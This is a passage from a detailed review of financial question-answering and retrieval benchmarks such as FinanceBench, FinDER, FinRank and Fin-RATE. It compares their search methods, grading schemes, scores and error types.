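| Embedding search for text like an answer that a model has made up (HyDE) | 44.1% | 0.318 |
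| Embedding search | 48.1% | 0.351 |
| Embedding search, with a short summary added to each document | 50.8% | 0.373 |
| Four phrasings of the question, results merged | 53.9% | 0.397 |
| BM25 | 55.2% | 0.411 |
| Merged search, repeated with a new query if the results look poor (CRAG) | 55.6% | 0.415 |
| BM25 and embedding search merged | 58.8% | 0.433 |
| Merged search, with a short summary added to each document | 61.0% | 0.454 |
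| Merged search, then a reranker | 75.8% | 0.605 |

BM25, which only matches words, beat a strong embedding model. Akarsu and colleagues attribute this to exact terms that occur in both the question and the document, such as periods and the names of companies and financial measures. Rewriting the questions added many of those terms, so the result may reflect T²-RAGBench more than the way people search. HyDE, which searches with a made-up answer, did worst because the answers contained made-up figures that led the search away from the right document.

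Reranking helped more than anything else here, although it had lowered the scores in the tests by Strich and colleagues. The results probably differ because of the rerankers. Strich and colleagues used a small one trained on web searches, while Akarsu and colleagues used a commercial one that its maker, Cohere, had tested on financial documents.

For about 31% of the questions, the merged search left the right document out of its top five results. GPT-5.4 sorted 100 of these failures by cause and attributed 73 to the layout of tables. A table may put "net income" and "2019" in different cells, so its text does not closely match the question "What was net income in 2019?" Another 20 questions needed a calculation, whose result may not appear in the document.

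The answer scores are harder to interpret. With the passage supplied, GPT-4.1 mini scored 35.0% on Number Match and GPT-5.4 scored 40.3%, far below the 72.7% that Strich and colleagues had reported for the older Llama model. Akarsu and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their prompt asked for just the number, which may have kept the models from writing out their calculations, or their scoring program may have read the answers differently. The gap also makes it uncertain how much accuracy models lose when they have to search for the passage. With the merged search, the two models scored 28.2% and 34.6%, a loss of about six or seven points, compared with the 32 points that Strich and colleagues had found.

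The prompt also told the models to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the documents did not contain the answer. Every question in the benchmark has a numerical reference answer, so that reply always scored zero, even when the search had failed and the reply was honest.

### FinDER: questions as professionals type them

A fund manager rarely spells out the company, date and formula the way a rewritten T²-RAGBench question does. *FinDER* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) started from about 7,000 requests in the database of a question-answering service for hedge fund analysts, portfolio managers and investment bankers. One request in a public copy of *FinDER* is "Delta in CBOE Data & Access Solutions rev from 2021-23." To answer it, a system has to interpret "delta" as change, "rev" as revenue, and CBOE as the exchange operator Cboe Global Markets. The reference answer is $539.2 million − $427.7 million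 = $111.5 million. By GPT-4o mini's count, about 90% of the requests contain at least three abbreviations or pieces of jargon.

An investment bank analyst and a certified public accountant looked for evidence in each company's latest 10-K, wrote answers from it and reviewed each other's work. OpenAI's o1 model put the answers into a uniform style. Only 15.5% of the requests call for a calculation, and the rest are about topics such as risks, governance or accounting policy. T²-RAGBench leaves out such questions because a program can't check a written answer by comparing numbers.

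Choi and colleagues dropped every request for which they found no evidence in the 10-K, leaving 5,703 requests about 490 companies. Nearly a fifth of the professionals' requests therefore could not be answered from the company's latest annual report. The benchmark does not test what a system does in such cases, although a few slipped through. One is about how community marketing affects the cost of winning customers at the clothing company Lululemon, and its reference answer begins with a statement that the passage lacks the figures to show this.

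The researchers tested search on a tenth of the requests, with the paragraphs of all the 10-Ks as the collection. They measured context recall rather than recall at 3, using a language model to split the reference answer into claims and check how many of them the top ten paragraphs support. BM25, which matches words, scored 11.7 out of 100, two mid-sized embedding models scored about 17 and 18, and E5-Mistral, a larger one, scored 26.0. BM25 came last here, but it beat a strong embedding model on T²-RAGBench. Abbreviated requests share fewer words with the documents, which probably explains much of the reversal.

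Short wording explains only part of the difficulty. When financial experts rewrote 500 of the requests in full, search precision, which measures how relevant the retrieved paragraphs were, rose from 25.7 to 33.9 for E5-Mistral and from 10.8 to 13.1 for BM25. Even well-written requests usually brought back the wrong paragraphs from complete 10-Ks, which contain many similar ones.

Four language models then answered the requests, and a model judge scored how well each answer agreed with the reference. The models scored 9 to 10 out of 100 without any documents, about 29 to 34 with the top ten paragraphs, and 60 to 68 with the right section of the report.

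Choi and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which is close to RAGBench's adherence, and answers written from search results scored 75 to 85. The models mostly reported accurately what they had found, but often had not found the information needed to answer the question. These systems would have scored well on a benchmark that tested only whether the passage supported the answer.

FinDER is closer to an analyst's work than T²-RAGBench, but it is harder to score because many of its requests have several reasonable answers. One request, "LULU's cash equivalents impact liquidity", is not phrased as a question. FinDER's documents are limited to each company's latest 10-K. A manager might well type "Harrow div cover, sustainable?", but without the newer 10-Q, the system could not calculate dividend cover for the latest twelve months.

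### FinRank: wrong passages that look right

When a system misses the right passage, the scores in the tests so far do not show whether it returned something irrelevant or a nearly identical passage from another year. The second error is more dangerous because it supplies a believable number. According to *Financial Evidence Crowding* (2026), the overall scores of T²-RAGBench and FinDER do not separate passages that break an explicit condition in the question, such as by covering the wrong period, from passages that merely compete on similar wording. The Fin-RATE benchmark examines such mix-ups across companies and years in detail.

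For *FinRank*, Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,185 questions by hand on the 10-K and 10-Q filings of 22 companies. Each question has a reference answer, one or more supporting passages, and several hard negatives, which are wrong passages chosen because they resemble the right ones. The hard negatives come from elsewhere in the same filing, from the company's filings for other periods, and from comparable companies.

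Even an embedding model with 7 billion parameters found only 44.8% of the supporting passages in its top ten results. Models with fewer than a billion parameters beat BM25 by at most 3.5 points. Surprisingly, an embedding model adapted to finance did 9.7 points worse than BM25. This may be because training on financial text teaches a model to group passages about operating margin together, while the question depends on which company's margin it is and in which year. BM25 scores a passage higher when it contains the right name and date.

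FinRank measures the effect of the hard negatives with a pairwise test, in which the system has to rank a right passage above a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. When Mansouri and colleagues replaced random wrong passages with the hard negatives, accuracy fell by 13.0 to 20.5 points, depending on the system. A benchmark whose wrong passages are mostly unrelated to the question will therefore overstate how well a search system would do among similar filings. FinRank's passages have to be chosen by hand, which helps explain why it covers 22 companies and FinDER covers 490.

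FinRank scores only the search, but its passages can also be used to test answers more strictly. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives a shuffled set of FinRank's supporting passages and hard negatives, usually about seven in all. The model's answer counts only if it is correct and cites a supporting passage.

An invented example from the same paper shows why the citation matters. The question is which of two companies, Halden Foods or Halden Logistics, had the larger operating margin in fiscal 2023. The draft answer correctly picks Halden Foods, with 14.2% against 12.5%, but 12.5% is the Halden Logistics margin for 2022. The 2023 figure was 11.8%. When the model checked its draft, it found both figures in the filings and left the answer unchanged. Scoring only the final answer would also have missed the error.

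## FinanceBench: questions on whole company filings

In FinanceBench, a system answers questions about complete company filings, some of them 250 pages long. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues introduced the benchmark in their 2023 paper, *FINANCEBENCH*. They argued that analysts spend much of their time finding information, so a test should include the search. Five of the six researchers worked at Patronus AI, which sells tools for testing language models.

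The full set has 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the United States, with answers from 361 filings published between 2015 and 2023. Three quarters of the filings are 10-Ks, and 93% of the questions concern them. The other filings are mostly 10-Qs, 8-Ks and earnings reports. Each question has a reference answer, the text that supports it and a page number. Only 150 of the questions are public, so other researchers have to test on those.

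### Three kinds of question

| Kind | Origin | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25 general analyst questions, each asked about 37 companies | 925 |
| Company-specific | An annotator wrote each one for a particular company and report | 1,323 |
| Template | A program built them from figures in the financial statements | 7,983 |

Islam and colleagues developed the 25 standard questions with financial analysts. One asks whether the company has paid a dividend in the last year, and another whether its operating margins have been consistent.

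Annotators, many of them treasury analysts, junior analysts and finance MBAs, wrote the company-specific questions. They were told to ask about things an analyst would want to know and to avoid plain lookups. When the researchers later reviewed the public sample, however, they found that many of these questions needed only extraction.

The researchers also sorted the standard and template questions by the reasoning they require. Of these 8,908 questions, 28% need only extraction, 66% need numerical reasoning and 6% (518 questions) need logical reasoning, such as judging whether a calculated value is healthy. Because the templates ask for figures, nearly all of the 518 are presumably standard questions, and would make up more than half of the standard set. Logical reasoning is a small share of the total because there are so many template questions.

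### What the templates left out

For the template questions, two annotators collected up to 18 common figures from each 10-K's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, covering 32 companies and the years 2015 to 2022. A program calculated ratios from these figures and inserted the results into question templates with varied wording. One question asks for PepsiCo's 2021 depreciation and amortization, taken from the cash flow statement, as a percentage of revenue.

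The annotators kept a figure only if they could establish it from a single statement. They typically kept 14 of the 18, because the others were unavailable or ambiguous. The program generated questions only from the figures they kept, so these questions leave out cases where an analyst has to report that a company does not disclose a figure, or has to choose between definitions.

This filter is reasonable because a program that writes thousands of questions needs inputs that nobody disputes. But, as with TAT-QA, it rules out a question about Harrow's invoice sales, which appear only in a note.

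Some of the standard questions come closer to testing whether a system will decline to give a figure. A question about inventory may not make sense for a technology company, and a question about gross margin may not make sense for a bank. In such cases the annotators wrote that the question did not apply and explained why. But recognizing that a question does not apply is easier than establishing that an applicable question has no answer anywhere in the filing.

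*Show Your Work* (2026), a newer benchmark covering the latest 10-K and 10-Q of 45 large US companies, deliberately includes questions with missing answers. The right response to 125 of its 1,000 questions is "not found", and these are scored separately. The paper also reports how often a system gives a wrong value whose evidence passes all the automatic checks. Each question comes with only three pages, though, so a system does not have to search a whole filing before concluding that an answer is missing.

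### Five test conditions

Islam and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2 under five conditions in November 2023. In the first, the models answered from memory, without documents. In the second, they received the page or pages containing the evidence. The third used an embedding search with a separate index for each filing, so the search covered only the right document. The fourth used an embedding search with one shared index for all the filings. In the fifth, the prompt contained the whole filing, with longer filings cut off at 95,000 to 100,000 tokens.

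Not every model ran under every condition. For some, the researchers also placed the question before the documents instead of after them. In total, they tested 16 configurations on the same 150 questions and graded all 2,400 answers by hand.

Graders marked each answer correct, incorrect or missing. They accepted small rounding errors and answers in billions when the question asked for millions. They marked a right answer incorrect if its reasoning contradicted the evidence, which is stricter than checking only the final answer. They also accepted answers that differed from the reference but were still valid, for instance on whether a company is "capital-intensive". A program could not have applied either of the last two rules, but hand grading is slow, which limits the number of questions.

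### Results in 2023

These are the main results, with the question after the documents:

| Condition | Model | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | GPT-4-Turbo | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| One shared index | Llama 2 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| One shared index | GPT-4-Turbo | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| One index per filing | Llama 2 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| One index per filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 11% | 39% |
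| Whole filing in the prompt | Claude 2 | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Whole filing in the prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Page supplied | GPT-4-Turbo | 85% | 15% | 0% |

In the best-known result, GPT-4-Turbo with the shared index answered 81% of the questions wrongly or not at all, and most of these were refusals. Llama 2 was correct just as often, but it gave wrong answers to 70% of the questions, some with long, plausible calculations. Final-answer accuracy would rate the two systems equally, but a fund manager could work with the first by looking up whatever it declined to answer, while the second would need checking every time.

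Search caused most of the failures. GPT-4-Turbo's score rose from 19% with the shared index to 50% when the search covered only the right filing, and to 79% when the model could read the filing directly. The shared index was the only document condition in which the system had to work out which company and year it needed. An analyst knows the company from the start but still has to choose the right period.

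Even with just the evidence page in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo scored only 85% when the question came last and 89% when it came first. The order mattered much more with the whole filing in the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo then scored 78% with the question last and 25% with the question first. The researchers suspected that the models lost track of the question over thousands of tokens.

### How much judgment the public questions need

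The public set contains 50 questions of each kind, so standard and company-specific questions have far more weight in it than in the full set. Even so, few of them require judgment. For Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning*, nine of the 150 were unusable because the documents were missing or the links broken. They sorted the other 141 by difficulty:

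| What the question requires | Questions |
|---|---|
| Retrieve one data point | 53 |
| Compare a few data points | 18 |
| Calculate the change in one figure over time | 8 |
| Calculate a measure from several figures | 47 |
| Calculate a measure and judge whether it is healthy | 9 |
| Explain the main causes of a change | 2 |
| Other unusually tricky questions | 4 |

Only 11 questions, or 8%, ask for a judgment about a calculated measure or an explanation of causes. Many questions that sound like analysis are lookups. An analyst might reasonably ask whether Harrow has paid a dividend in the last year, but the answer is in the cash flow statement, and the fund manager wanted to know whether Harrow could keep paying.

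One example from Nguyen and colleagues shows how a system deals with a question that needs several figures. It concerns Verizon's quick ratio, which compares the money a company has or will soon collect with the bills due within a year. An ordinary RAG system searched once and replied that its passages lacked the necessary figures. The researchers then put the same kind of search inside a loop, in which the model gathers information, decides what is still missing and searches again. The second system found the three figures and calculated

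(2,605 + 24,506) / 50,171 = 0.54

from cash, customer receivables and current liabilities in millions of dollars. It added that the ratio might point to weak liquidity. An analyst would go on to ask how much this matters for a company whose customers pay every month, and a question like this gives a system little reason to go that far.

On the 41 questions that Nguyen and colleagues kept for testing, the loop raised the share of correct answers from 37% to 85%. On the harder questions, which need at least a calculation from several figures, the share rose from 16% to 79%. Both setups used GPT-3.5, so the gain came from searching repeatedly.

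### Scores in 2026

Agents now do this kind of repeated search, and they answer most of the public questions correctly. In *AgenticRAG*, a Microsoft study, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave models tools to search all the documents, find words within one document, open a document at a chosen line, and summarize what they had found when their working memory filled up. With these tools, GPT-5 mini answered 92.0% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 91.8%. When the researchers supplied the evidence pages, GPT-5 mini scored 94.0%, only two points, or three questions, higher than when it had to search.

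The agent used about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search. Suresh and colleagues also list an ordinary RAG system at 24.24%, which cannot be a share of 150 questions, since 36 correct answers would be 24.00% and 37 would be 24.67%. The ordinary system may have faced a different set of questions, so the size of the agent's apparently enormous improvement is uncertain.

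Their collection was also small. It held only the 84 filings that the public questions cite, so every filing was the right source for at least one question and there were few near-duplicates from other years. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, used a collection of 366 filings, and an agent running GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%. The agent's instructions and search rules came from work on US Treasury documents. Its answers were scored by a model judge that was given only the agent's answer and the reference answer, and that rejected anything missing an essential part. Suresh and colleagues also used a model judge but reviewed its results by hand. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 19-point gap.

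| Test | Documents | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Evidence pages supplied | GPT-5 mini | 94.0% |
| Suresh and colleagues | The 84 cited filings | GPT-5 mini | 92.0% |
| Zhu, Huang and colleagues | 366 filings | GPT-5.4 | 73.2% |

Another experiment in *Bad Genius* shows how easily a score on so few questions can mislead a team. An automatic method rewrote the software around the model, including its instructions, search rules and tool settings, and kept whichever of nine versions scored highest on 30 of the questions. That version scored 84.4% on those 30, against 81.1% for the original. On 45 questions not used by the method, it scored 67.1%, against 76.9% for the original. Anyone who uses the public questions to develop a system and then reports a score on them runs the same risk. The questions have also been online since 2023, so newer models may have been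 trained on the answers.

The highest score, 98.7% (148 of 150 questions), comes from VectifyAI's *Mafin2.5-FinanceBench* (2025), which evaluates the company's own system searching a single database of all the documents. VectifyAI published its evaluation code, and its own human annotators decided the questions it considered ambiguous, invalid or open to several answers. That is a reasonable way to treat flawed questions, and Islam and colleagues had also accepted valid alternative answers. But VectifyAI was grading its own product, and its score is higher than GPT-5 mini's when that model was given the evidence pages, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

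### Finding the filing and missing the page

Systems that search only once still do badly. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) measured where these systems go wrong in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*. For each public question, they checked whether the top five passages included one from the right filing. They also calculated page recall, the share of the evidence pages that had a passage in the top five. If a ratio needs the balance sheet and the income statement and the search finds only one of them, page recall is 1/2.

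| Search method | Right filing in the top five | Evidence pages found |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32% | 7% |
| BM25 and embedding search merged | 61% | 23% |
| Embedding search | 88% | 34% |
| Embedding search with made-up answers, then a reranker | 93% | 46% |
| Embedding model trained to pick pages | 95% | 55% |

The best method nearly always found the right filing but missed almost half of the evidence pages. When Kobeissi and Langlais restricted ordinary embedding search to the right filing, it found only 60% of those pages.

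BM25 came last, as it had on FinDER's abbreviated requests, although it beat embedding search on T²-RAGBench. FinanceBench's questions usually name the company and year but were not rewritten with reference to the passage's wording, which may be why matching words helps less here.

The model trained to pick pages did best on the template questions, where it found 81% of the evidence pages. Those questions rely on financial statements, which look much alike in every 10-K. On earnings reports, the model found only 10% of the evidence pages, while the best untrained method found 36%. A note about selling invoices, like Harrow's, is more like the earnings reports, because it has no standard place or form that a model could learn from other companies' reports.

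Better search did not guarantee a right answer. Kobeissi and Langlais's small language model, with 7 billion parameters, produced a matching number for only 34% of the template questions, even when the search was limited to the evidence pages. GPT-5 mini reached 94% when given the pages, which suggests that a stronger model removes most of that difficulty, although the two tests scored answers differently.

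### A minimum standard

VectifyAI complains that FinanceBench consists mainly of simple retrieval from one document, while real financial work requires several searches across several documents. Its description of FinanceBench is largely true, since the evidence for each public question comes from one filing.

Islam and colleagues meant the questions to be clear-cut and straightforward, as a "minimum performance standard" rather than a test of everything an analyst does, and they acknowledged that some were simplistic. They left out comparisons between companies partly because the analysts they interviewed mostly asked about one company at a time. They also noted that analysts ask follow-up questions, which a set of single questions cannot reproduce.

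On those terms, easy questions are a strength. A system that cannot find Boeing's cost of goods sold in a 10-K isn't ready for harder work, and in 2023 the benchmark showed that systems companies were already starting to adopt weren't ready either. A high score is less useful to a buyer than a low one, because a system can pass without combining filings, choosing a definition or reporting that a figure is missing.

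But a minimum standard needs a pass mark, and FinanceBench has none. If the questions really are basic, a system that scores 92% gets about one basic question in twelve wrong, which few investment firms would accept from a junior analyst. Some of those errors may come from faults in the reference answers, which later audits examined, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them from the system's own mistakes.

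Researchers still use FinanceBench, often alongside harder questions. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) tests a system of several cooperating agents on FinanceBench and FinDER, and adds 114 questions that require more precise handling of periods and business units, as well as evidence from several places. *FinVerify* (2026) uses 67 of FinanceBench's questions to test whether software can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

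### Spörer's test of single annual reports

The FinanceBench results include no human score, but a newer benchmark, Financial Touchstone, has a human baseline. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about 495 English-language annual reports from 22 countries. Some of the reports exceed 700 pages.

The benchmark uses the same six questions for each report. They cover the key financial measures, the three kinds of cash flow, total revenue, revenue growth, the business segments and the company's legal form. Earlier research had identified 169 kinds of question in analysts' reports, so six is a narrow selection, as Spörer acknowledges. But using the same six throughout makes it possible to compare reports from different countries.

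For each question, an embedding search picked five passages of 1,000 tokens from the right report, and every model received the same five. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged most of the answers. Its instructions allowed an answer about key financial measures to pass with 60% of the measures in the reference answer, as long as it included headline figures such as revenue and net income. That would be too lenient for an analyst who needed every figure.

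In the human baseline, annotators answered 82.8% of questions correctly and made unsupported claims in 2.8% of answers. They worked full-time for several weeks, without time pressure and with instructions to double-check every answer, so Spörer regards the result as an upper limit on what people would achieve in ordinary practice. Their common mistakes included confusing a division's figures with the whole company's and missing half of a table that continued on another page.

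Three models scored higher than the human baseline: Claude Opus 4.6 with 88.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 86.7% and Kimi K2.6 with 83.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.6% but made unsupported claims in 0.08% of its answers, a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the answers, which may have raised its score.

The comparison with people has a larger problem. The models' scores leave out the questions on which the search failed to supply enough information, while the human score covers the whole task, including finding the information. The search failed on 575 of the 2,967 questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 12% or 13% of those correctly. Counting every question gives

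(2,392 × 88.4% + 575 × 12.5%) / 2,967 = 74%

which is well below the 82.8% that people achieved. Given the right passages, the best models match or beat careful annotators, but the complete system with this simple search does not.

Across all 20 models, search problems caused 48.9% of the 20,682 failures. Average accuracy was 77.9% when the retrieved passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they were not. The share of failures caused by search depends on the search method, which Spörer kept simple so that the models could be compared on equal terms. Supplying ten passages instead of five, or reranking them, brought no gain that Spörer considered worthwhile. When the passages were insufficient, an agent like the one at Microsoft could have opened the report and kept reading.

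Spörer contrasts these results with FinanceBench, where "its best model (GPT-4) achieved only 19% accuracy". That was GPT-4-Turbo's score with the shared index. The same model reached 79% with the whole filing in the prompt, which is the fairer comparison for a benchmark that specifies which report to use.

The scores also changed between versions of the benchmark. University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025) reported 91.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first version, 15 points more than the same model scored in 2026. In between, Spörer reworded all six questions, corrected some reference answers and tightened the judge's instructions. The human baseline still came from the first version, which is another reason to be careful about claims that models have overtaken people.

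Some of the remaining errors are debatable. Only two of the 20 models gave the reference answer when asked for Unilever's business segments in 2021. That answer lists five areas for growth, including skin care and plant-based foods. The other models tended to name the three divisions for which Unilever reports results: Beauty & Personal Care, Foods & Refreshment and Home Care. Many analysts would do the same, since those are the segments with published sales and profits.

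## Fin-RATE: comparing companies and following one company over time

Each FinanceBench question covers one company, but investors choose between companies. Before selling Harrow's shares, the fund manager would probably ask whether a rival looked better and whether Harrow's position had worsened over several years. Fin-RATE, a 2026 benchmark, has 2,500 questions that compare companies, 2,500 that follow one company over time, and 2,500 about a single passage.

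### How correct figures make a wrong comparison

A system looking up a figure has to find the right company, year and line. If it is comparing two figures, it also has to check whether they measure the same thing over the same period, because they often don't.

Companies end their financial years in different months. Harrow's 2026 figures cover July 2025 to June 2026, while the latest annual report from a rival that follows the calendar year may only run to December 2025. Year labels can also be confusing. The chipmaker Nvidia calls the year that ended in January 2024 its fiscal 2024, although all but four weeks of it fell in 2023.

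Companies also change the segments they report results for. A company that moves a product line from one segment to another usually recalculates earlier years to match. The 2025 report may then give different 2024 revenue for those segments than the 2024 report did, and only the newer figures are comparable with 2025. Companies restate figures for other reasons, such as correcting an error. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) describes the same problem in comparing companies, which group and name their segments differently even when their businesses are similar.

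The hardest mismatch to notice is when the same label has two meanings. Suppose the manager asks whether Harrow or Calder Industrial, another invented company, has the higher gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of sales).

| $ million | Harrow Tools | Calder Industrial |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost of sales, as reported | 2,600 | 1,860 |
| Gross margin, as reported | 35% | 38% |
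| Shipping costs reported under selling expenses | 0 | 180 |
| Gross margin with shipping in cost of sales | 35% | 32% |

Harrow includes the cost of shipping goods to customers in its cost of sales, while Calder puts it under selling expenses. A system that reads every reported figure correctly will therefore answer that Calder's margin is three points higher, although Harrow's is three points higher on the same basis. Checking each number against its source would not reveal the mistake.

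### SECQUE: comparison with the pages supplied

*SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier benchmark with questions that span companies and periods. Three financial experts wrote its 565 questions on 45 filings from 29 companies, and two more experts reviewed them. Of the questions, 220 ask for comparisons or trends, 188 for ratios, 85 about risks and 72 for an analyst's insight. Each question had to be one that an analyst would care about and that could be answered objectively from the supplied pages alone.

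One question asks how Nvidia's interest coverage (operating profit divided by interest expense) changed from 2023 to 2024. The reference answer is a rise from 16.1 (4,224 / 262) to 128.3 (32,972 / 257). The years are Nvidia's fiscal years, so 2024 ended in January 2024.

GPT-4o scored each answer five times from 0 to 2, and an answer earned full marks if its scores added up to at least 6. One 2 and four 1s, which meant partial credit, were therefore enough. Ben Yoash and colleagues chose that threshold because it best matched experts' marks on 124 answers, most of them hard to judge. The experts agreed with about 90% of the judge's full marks, but agreement may be lower on new answers because the threshold was fitted to these.

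GPT-4o was also the best of the seven models tested, earning full marks on 69% of the questions. The models did about as well on comparisons as on ratios, and better on risks. An expert had already picked the text supplied for each question, which averaged about five pages, so SECQUE tests whether a model can compare figures without having to search for them.

### How the Fin-RATE questions were made

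Fin-RATE draws on filings from 43 companies between 2020 and 2025, divided into 15,311 passages. The filings include 10-Ks, 10-Qs, 8-Ks and proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before votes. About 73% of the questions use a 10-K.

| Kind of question | What it asks for | Passages per question | Words supplied per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | Facts and reasoning within one passage | 1.00 | 802 |
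| Several companies, one topic | Differences between companies in the same year | 5.61 | 43,674 |
| One company over time | Changes between reports from different years | 3.05 | 35,698 |

A language model wrote the questions and the reference answers. For a single-document question, it worked from one passage and had to name the company and year. For a comparison, it first summarized the relevant section of each company's report and wrote questions and answers from the summaries. For tracking over time, it worked with text from different years of the same company's reports. Automatic checks removed faulty items, and people reviewed all the rest. They confirmed that the filings supported each statement and that every cited passage contributed to the answer, and they recalculated the numbers.

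This process made 7,500 questions possible, more than thirteen times as many as SECQUE has. It also left out one of the main difficulties of comparison, which is that companies often disclose different things. The model was instructed to skip any topic on which one company had no information, and not to use phrases such as "not disclosed" in an answer. If Calder's reports did not mention invoice sales, the manager would need to know that Calder's cash flow might not be comparable with Harrow's.

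The reviewers also checked units and periods, but their published criteria do not cover whether two companies define a measure the same way. A reviewer could trace 35% and 38% to the filings, redo the divisions, and approve a reference answer that named Calder.

The published comparison example asks how Eagle Materials and Veracyte described the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic in their 2020 risk disclosures. According to the reference answer, Eagle described a possible harm, while Veracyte described one that had already happened. Eagle makes building materials and Veracyte sells medical tests, so few investors would choose between them. Eagle's fiscal year ends in March, so it filed its report in May 2021, when infection rates had improved, while Veracyte filed in February. Fin-RATE labels both reports 2020, though Eagle calls its year fiscal 2021. The question tests whether a model can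 keep two long texts apart, but not whether it can judge which companies and periods are comparable, as an analyst does.

### Grading with three judges

For each reference answer, a language model listed three to five key points that a correct answer must contain. Three model judges (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) then labeled each response:

- **Correct:** it covers all the key points and contradicts none of them.
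- **Partial:** it contains no errors but misses something important.
- **Incorrect:** it contradicts the reference answer.
- **Failure:** it is empty or off the subject.

Accuracy is the share of answers labeled correct, so an answer that misses one key point gets no credit. This suits requests like the manager's, in which every part has to be right. But the judges had only the question, the reference answer, the key points and the response, not the filings, and were told to penalize extra claims only if they contradicted the reference. An answer could therefore add an invented fact and still be labeled correct.

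The researchers converted the labels to 0, 1, 3 or 5 points and took a weighted average. They chose the weights to match human marks on a sample of 4,500 items, and the combined judgment agreed with the human marks 89% to 90% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 70% of the weight on single-document questions, and GPT-5 has 74% on the other two kinds. If GPT-5 labels a comparison correct and the other two judges label it incorrect, the score is

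0.74 × 5 + 0.26 × 1 = 3.96

which presumably rounds to 4 and counts as correct. GPT-5 could thus approve a comparison by itself, and it was also one of the models tested.

### Results with the passages supplied

The researchers tested 17 models with the right passages supplied. These are some of the accuracy scores:

| Model | One document | Several companies | One company over time |
|---|---|---|---|
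| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Average of all 17 models | 28.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |

Fin-RATE's published summary reports that accuracy fell by 18.60% when models went from questions about single documents to tracking a company over time, and by 14.35% when they went to comparing companies. But in the full results, the larger fall is for comparisons. The summary's figures are percentage points. Relative to its accuracy on single documents, the average model lost about 65% on comparisons and about 50% on tracking over time.

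GPT-5 scored about 43% on all three kinds of question, so not every model does worse when it has to compare reports. The models that did worse may have struggled with the length of the input as well as the comparison. A comparison question came with about 54 times as much text as a single-document question, and small models often lose track of long inputs. Qwen3-8B gave an empty or off-topic answer to more than half of the comparison questions. The change in the judges' weights may also have affected the scores. To show how much of the fall comes from comparing, Fin-RATE would need short comparison questions, or single-document questions that come with 40,000 words of text.

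Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, scored highest on single documents but answered only 3.3% of the comparisons correctly. The researchers suggest that finance models train mostly on single documents, learn familiar patterns, and use these to guess at relations between companies.

The single-document scores are low for passages that average 800 words. Of GPT-4.1's answers to these questions, 46% were partial and only 15% were incorrect. Some of the partial answers may have left out things the manager would need. Others may have been reasonable but emphasized different points from the ones the language model had listed.

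### Thirteen types of error

Fin-RATE sorts failures into 13 types, in four groups:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Search | The right passage is missing; it ranks too low; irrelevant passages crowd it out |
| Writing the answer | Invented information; self-contradiction; conclusions that go too far; failure to combine evidence |
| Financial detail | Imprecise number; wrong unit or scale; wrong period; wrong calculation |
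| Understanding the task | Misread question; failure to pick out the relevant part of a long text |

Fin-RATE subdivides invented information into made-up numbers, made-up facts about a company, unsupported comparisons and unsupported trends. It also subdivides misread questions by whether the model mistook the purpose, the company or the measure.

When given the passages, models made many more unsupported comparisons and mixed up companies much more often on comparison questions than on single-document questions. On questions tracking one company over time, 35% of errors came from misunderstanding the question's purpose, and models often summarized each year instead of describing the change. Only 5% came from using the wrong period, but these errors can be serious. In one case, a share of revenue fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023. The model found both figures but swapped the years, so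 it reported a rise.

Missing evidence was the main search failure. The system retrieved none of the right passages in 75.44% of comparisons that required a search. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the results did not cover every company, so the model had to make the comparison with some or all of the evidence for at least one company missing.

The counts of the other error types are less reliable. The researchers counted an error type if any one of the three judges reported it, which inflates the totals. The definition of invented information also includes claims that the evidence does not support, and judges who cannot see the evidence are poorly placed to identify those.

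### Whether search is the bottleneck

To measure the effect of search, the researchers gave four models the top five passages from BM25, from an embedding search, or from a merger of the two. They tried two embedding models and usually added a reranker. The test used 500 questions of each kind, and for comparison and tracking it included only questions with at most five right passages. In this table, each search score is the best of five setups:

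| Model | One document: supplied / search | Several companies: supplied / search | Over time: supplied / search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.0% / 26.2% | 43.6% / 10.8% | 43.5% / 18.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% / 23.8% | 13.5% / 3.6% | 19.7% / 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1% / 8.2% | 3.1% / 1.0% | 8.2% / 1.6% |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% / 10.8% | 3.3% / 1.2% | 9.7% / 3.0% |

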